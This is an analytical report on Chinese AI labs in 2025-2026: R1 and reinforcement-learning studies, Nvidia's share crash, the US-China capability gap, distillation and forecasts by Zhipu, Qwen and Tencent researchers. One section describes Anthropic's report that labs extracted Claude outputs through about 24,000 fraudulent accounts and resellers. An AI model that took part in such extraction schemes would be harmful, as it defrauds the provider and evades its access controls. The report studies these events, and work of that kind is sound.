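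DeepSeek's own researchers had found this pattern a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, Shao, Wang and colleagues reported that RL improved the majority answer but not the chance that at least one answer was right. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* RL-trained models did better when each model had a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original base models caught up and often overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern also appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass the tests by chance, whereas a mathematics answer may be a small whole number that a model can guess.

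A month later Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia published contrary evidence in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some of the puzzles the starting model failed at every attempt, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, training barely widened the range of problems the model could solve, or even narrowed it.

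The speaker's claim therefore holds for much of the RL that labs did in early 2025, but not as a general rule. Longer training on more varied problems can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve at the start, perhaps because it learns steps on easier problems and then combines them on harder ones. None of these studies compared R1 with V3's base model in this way, and the Nvidia team's starting model had already learned from R1's outputs. Whether R1 could solve anything that its base model couldn't is still unsettled.

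### Why R1 caused a sensation

The February essay attributed 70% of the sensation to open source and 30% to the improvement in intelligence. It argued that Meta's Llama models, which were also open, had never caused such excitement because they weren't intelligent enough, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap and very capable but closed. Patel and colleagues made the same observation about the reasoning version of Flash, which Google had released a month before R1 at a lower price and with little public reaction.

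These examples suggest that R1 needed both openness and ability to cause such a reaction. If so, any split of the credit between them means little. If openness were worth 70 points out of 100 on its own, Llama should have caused most of the same reaction. Still, the author was probably right that the model's ability alone could not explain the reaction.

The essay also lists causes that had little to do with the technology. The app was free, searched the web and showed users its reasoning, which other chatbots mostly hid. It arrived just before the Spring Festival, when Chinese people have time to try new apps, and its writing impressed the public more than its mathematics did. The essay cites the contrast with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced, but gets the order wrong, since the announcement came the day after R1's release.

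Speakers at the closed-door meeting saw no mass move to DeepSeek among programmers, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed coding instructions better and Anthropic had trained it to use tools. The essay's author agreed and expected consumer chatbots to suffer most.

### The forecast for computing power

On 27 January, the day after the meeting, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $592.7 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). That day, *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's efficiency had raised doubts about the need to spend so heavily on Nvidia's best chips.

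The speakers had already discussed that worry. They expected short-term pressure on share prices but no lasting drop in demand. One argued that Nvidia would grow as long as AI did, and that the real danger would come when AI matured into a standard product like electricity, because cheaper specialised chips could then replace Nvidia's. One speaker called Stargate OpenAI's attempt to save itself, while another thought the expense made sense for a company exploring the unknown. The February essay was more emphatic, predicting that demand would "explode" in the medium and long term. It argued that DeepSeek had brought everyone to the same level and that the next advance would need at least ten times as many chips.

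Spending did keep rising. By mid-February Nvidia's shares had climbed back above their pre-crash level, and Alphabet planned to invest $75 billion in 2025, 42% more than the year before (Xinmin Weekly gives both figures). The magazine also cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta would together spend over $320 billion in 2025, up from $246 billion in 2024. But these budgets are weak evidence that cheaper models create more demand. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion plan on 3 January, before R1's release, and several of the increases had already been reported when the essay appeared. Patel and colleagues gave more direct evidence at the end of January, reporting that DeepSeek's models were already affecting the prices of H100 and H200 chips.

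DeepSeek's own accounts support the same conclusion. It reportedly spent 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, almost 300 times the headline cost of V3, though that money also paid for chips to serve its users.

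## 2025 to 2026: Zhipu, MiniMax and the distance from US labs

At Li Guangmi's closed-door meeting in January 2025, one speaker estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States in AI, and closer in some areas. The speaker said many people had assumed the gap was two years, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the notes. A few weeks later, the February essay described DeepSeek as undoubtedly ahead of Meta's Llama but "still far away" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the English version on Coinlive.

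### Months behind, or far behind

These judgments sound contradictory, but they measure different things. The speaker was estimating a delay, meaning how long a Chinese lab takes to match what an American one has already released. R1 had followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, which falls within the range. The essay's author was comparing the models that people could use in early 2025. If the leader's capability rises by *g* each month and the follower is *L* months behind, the distance between them is roughly

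distance = g × L

Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can calculate this exactly. But a lab can be only a few months behind the leaders and still far behind in quality if the leaders are improving quickly.

The two also focused on different abilities. One speaker at the meeting said that reasoning was relatively easy to catch up in because model design had hardly changed, and that catching up in long texts or images from scratch would have been harder. DeepSeek had dropped images and audio to concentrate on language. The essay's example of an underrated American model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which its author praised partly because it handled every kind of input. R1 therefore showed a short delay in reasoning, where it was easiest to catch up.

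The two texts mostly agree on who would set the next direction. A speaker said that China was largely reproducing known solutions and that every lab now had to find whatever came after reasoning. The essay's author thought it would be hard for anyone to overtake the leaders with the transformer architecture, and hoped somebody would explore a new one. According to a caption in the same essay, DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in one year, but according to the text above it, DeepSeek had not closed the gap completely. Perhaps the author meant only that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap quickly.

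### The ceiling on distillation

Both texts also contain the argument that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps a lab catch up but can't take it past the leader. It is easiest to see in the mathematics of imitation. Suppose that a teacher model gives each possible answer *y* to a question with probability T(y), and the student gives it with probability S(y). Training the student on the teacher's answers minimises

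L = −Σ T(y) log S(y)

which is smallest when S(y) equals T(y) for every answer. A perfect student of a teacher that is right 60% of the time will also be right 60% of the time.

A lab that can check the teacher's answers can train the student only on the correct ones, and the student may then beat 60%. But if the teacher never gets a question right, there are no correct answers to train on, and the student would have to find the solution itself, for example through reinforcement learning. A speaker at the meeting noted that distilled models can improve a lot once a lab applies reinforcement learning.

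The speakers had practical objections too. Distillation makes a model's answers less varied, which limits how good it can become. It is also hard to use on open-ended tasks, where results can't be scored reliably. A team that only copies may never learn to solve the underlying technical problems, which would leave it unprepared when the technology changes. One participant was less worried and thought being a "good student" might be a profitable business.

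The author wasn't sure how much of this applied to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had used a lot of distilled reasoning in pretraining, the author would be less impressed, because the basic intelligence would have come from the leading labs. The author thought distillation was unlikely to produce a better base model than theirs, but saw a chance of surpassing them if the R1-Zero method proved reliable. That fits the mathematics, because R1-Zero learned from a program that checked its answers rather than by imitating a teacher.

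### Anthropic's accusation

A year later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Zhipu, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers.

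| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic attributed the accounts to the labs with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate about where industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate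 method and says leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

Anthropic also claimed that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved any lab's model, so its figures don't establish this. If each of Moonshot's exchanges had contained 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, they would total 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2. The exchanges could have mattered far more in later training, where data sets are small. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 examples, and MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times that. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, since it competes with these labs and supports export controls, which it argued the findings justify.

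Some of the alleged uses of Claude go beyond the imitation that Overseas Unicorn's speakers discussed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a student model trained this way can in principle write better answers than its teacher, though it is still limited by how well the teacher can judge.

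Allegedly, MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new release can thus raise the limit on what such a follower can achieve, and the follower can stay close behind as long as the leader keeps releasing models and fails to shut it out. The January 2025 notes and the February essay do not discuss MiniMax, and both predate the Hong Kong listings of MiniMax and Zhipu.

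### Zhipu turns to coding

Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, just after Zhipu's listing. Li Guangmi moderated its panel, with Tang Jie of Zhipu, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a talk, and DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the proceedings from a transcript by a Chinese technology account, and Geopolitechs translates the panel.

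Tang told the panel that Zhipu had been among the first Chinese companies to build a chatbot in 2023. When it launched, around August or September, a dozen rivals were already available, and none attracted as many users as its maker had hoped. Tang concluded that chat alone didn't solve people's problems. He thought DeepSeek's success then ended the contest over chatbots. After intense arguments at the start of 2025, Zhipu bet on coding.

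His account fits the February essay's prediction that chatbots would suffer most from DeepSeek. The essay's author also thought large companies and governments would be slow to switch, because they buy from suppliers they trust. Zhipu already had many public-sector customers, so by this reasoning that part of its business was fairly safe. In coding, however, it was entering the market where, in the author's view, an American model was keeping its users best.

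Zhipu released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent abilities, on 28 July 2025. Tang said it led the Chinese models that day, but that they constantly overtook one another. Users soon found that it produced code full of bugs when they asked for a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt. Such a program needs an interface, a scoring system and rules for how the plants and zombies fight, all working together. Zhipu responded by collecting a large number of programming environments that could automatically check whether code worked. It used them for reinforcement learning, along with some fine-tuning on examples, and Tang reported very good scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench.

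Yao expected business customers to pay only for the best coding model. He described a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model might get nine right and a weaker one five, and the engineer then has to find and fix the failures. The essay had similarly argued that an agent model 5% or 10% better would have a much larger lead on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and every step must be right, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability pⁿ. Over 20 steps, a model with *p* = 0.95 succeeds about 36% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.90 only 12%. In practice, agents can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

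A speaker at the January 2025 meeting had been more hopeful about cheap models, and thought an open model with 95% of a closed model's performance would put heavy pressure on closed providers. That may be true for short questions, where errors don't accumulate, but it is harder to believe for long coding tasks.

### The shortage of computing power

Tang warned in his talk that although China's open models had made people feel good, the gap with American labs might still be widening, because most American models were closed. Anyone with access to a closed model can still test it, so his argument is stronger for models that American labs use internally and haven't released, which no public comparison includes.

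Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. The essay's author had already written that the leading American labs had 10 to 30 times more resources. Lin thought it also mattered how companies used their computing power. OpenAI and others put a great deal of it into research on the next generation, while Qwen used most of its computing power to deliver products to customers. In a hypothetical case, an American lab has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival and uses half of it for research, while the rival uses a tenth of its own. The American lab then has 50 times as much for research, so comparing total chips can understate the difference.

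The closed-door notes claim that a follower needs only a tenth of the pioneer's computation. At the low end of Lin's range, a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's computation would have roughly enough to keep reproducing American work. At the high end, with a hundredth, it would have only a tenth of what it needed even for that. The follower's advantage also disappears once a lab tries something that nobody has proved possible. This is perhaps the best explanation of how Chinese labs could stay within months of the leaders and still be badly placed to overtake them.

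Both Lin and Yao saw some benefit in scarcity. Lin said that rich labs waste chips, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computer systems together. He also regretted a missed opportunity in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still be transformers by then. He couldn't commit himself, though models were still transformers in 2026.

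### The odds of a Chinese leader

Li closed the panel by asking how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what that would require.

| Speaker | Answer | Reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu | "Quite high", no figure | China quickly reproduces and improves proven ideas. It needs advanced chip-making machines, business customers willing to pay and more researchers who take risks |
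| Lin Junyang | 20%, which he called very optimistic | American labs have more computing power and a historical head start |
| Yang Qiang | No figure | China caught up on the internet and built leading applications such as WeChat |
| Tang Jie | No figure | China is behind in research, but younger researchers are bolder and conditions are improving |

eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported the odds as less than 20% "by their estimates", as if the speakers had agreed. The figure was Lin's alone, he said 20% and not less, and Yao was much more optimistic.

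They may have been answering different questions, because Li did not specify whether leading meant in research, model quality or sales. Yang Qiang talked mainly about applications, and Lin about computing and research. Yao compared AI with electric cars, which China did not invent but now makes very well. Earlier in the panel he had named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead any new approach that appeared by 2027. His two answers are consistent if he thought a Chinese company could take the lead by improving on someone else's idea.

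The forecasts are the speakers', but Li also gave some views of his own. He asked how China could go from follower to leader, which assumes that it was still a follower. He expected Zhipu and Qwen to have their own "Claude moments" in 2026, and called for more money and computing power for young Chinese researchers. He hoped China might produce several scientists of the stature of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in three to five years. Li runs an investment firm that bought into DeepSeek later that year, so his interest in this was commercial as well as patriotic.

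### How the judgments held up in 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came so close to the best closed American models on some benchmarks that the February essay's phrase "far away" no longer described the best Chinese model, although the author had been writing about DeepSeek in early 2025. The prediction that overtaking would be hard has held up better, since K3 did not take a general lead. Moonshot also departed somewhat from its rivals' path by replacing most of the standard attention layers with ones that need less computation, a partial version of the new architecture that the author had hoped for. How much Claude contributed to K3 is unknown, because Anthropic's accusation came five months before K3's release and does not identify the models that Moonshot trained on the data.

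Outside estimates of the gap vary partly because they compare different things. The Council on Foreign Relations, looking ahead to 2026, put the American companies' lead at seven months and attributed it partly to export controls. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the research firm Rhodium Group, rated China and a group it calls the "G7+" as equal in AI models, the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as ahead in energy. Yao and Lin had described China similarly in January, as having plenty of electricity and too few chips.

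The Council's figure of seven months falls within the range of three to nine months that the speaker gave in January 2025. The gap in capability could still be widening, as Tang fears. If the leaders improve twice as fast and the follower stays seven months behind, that gap doubles.

Benchmark scores like K3's are also an imperfect guide to how useful a model is. Yao told the AGI-Next panel that China put a lot of weight on leaderboards, and he praised DeepSeek for caring less about them. He said that Claude might not come top in programming tests, but that everyone knew it was among the most usable models.
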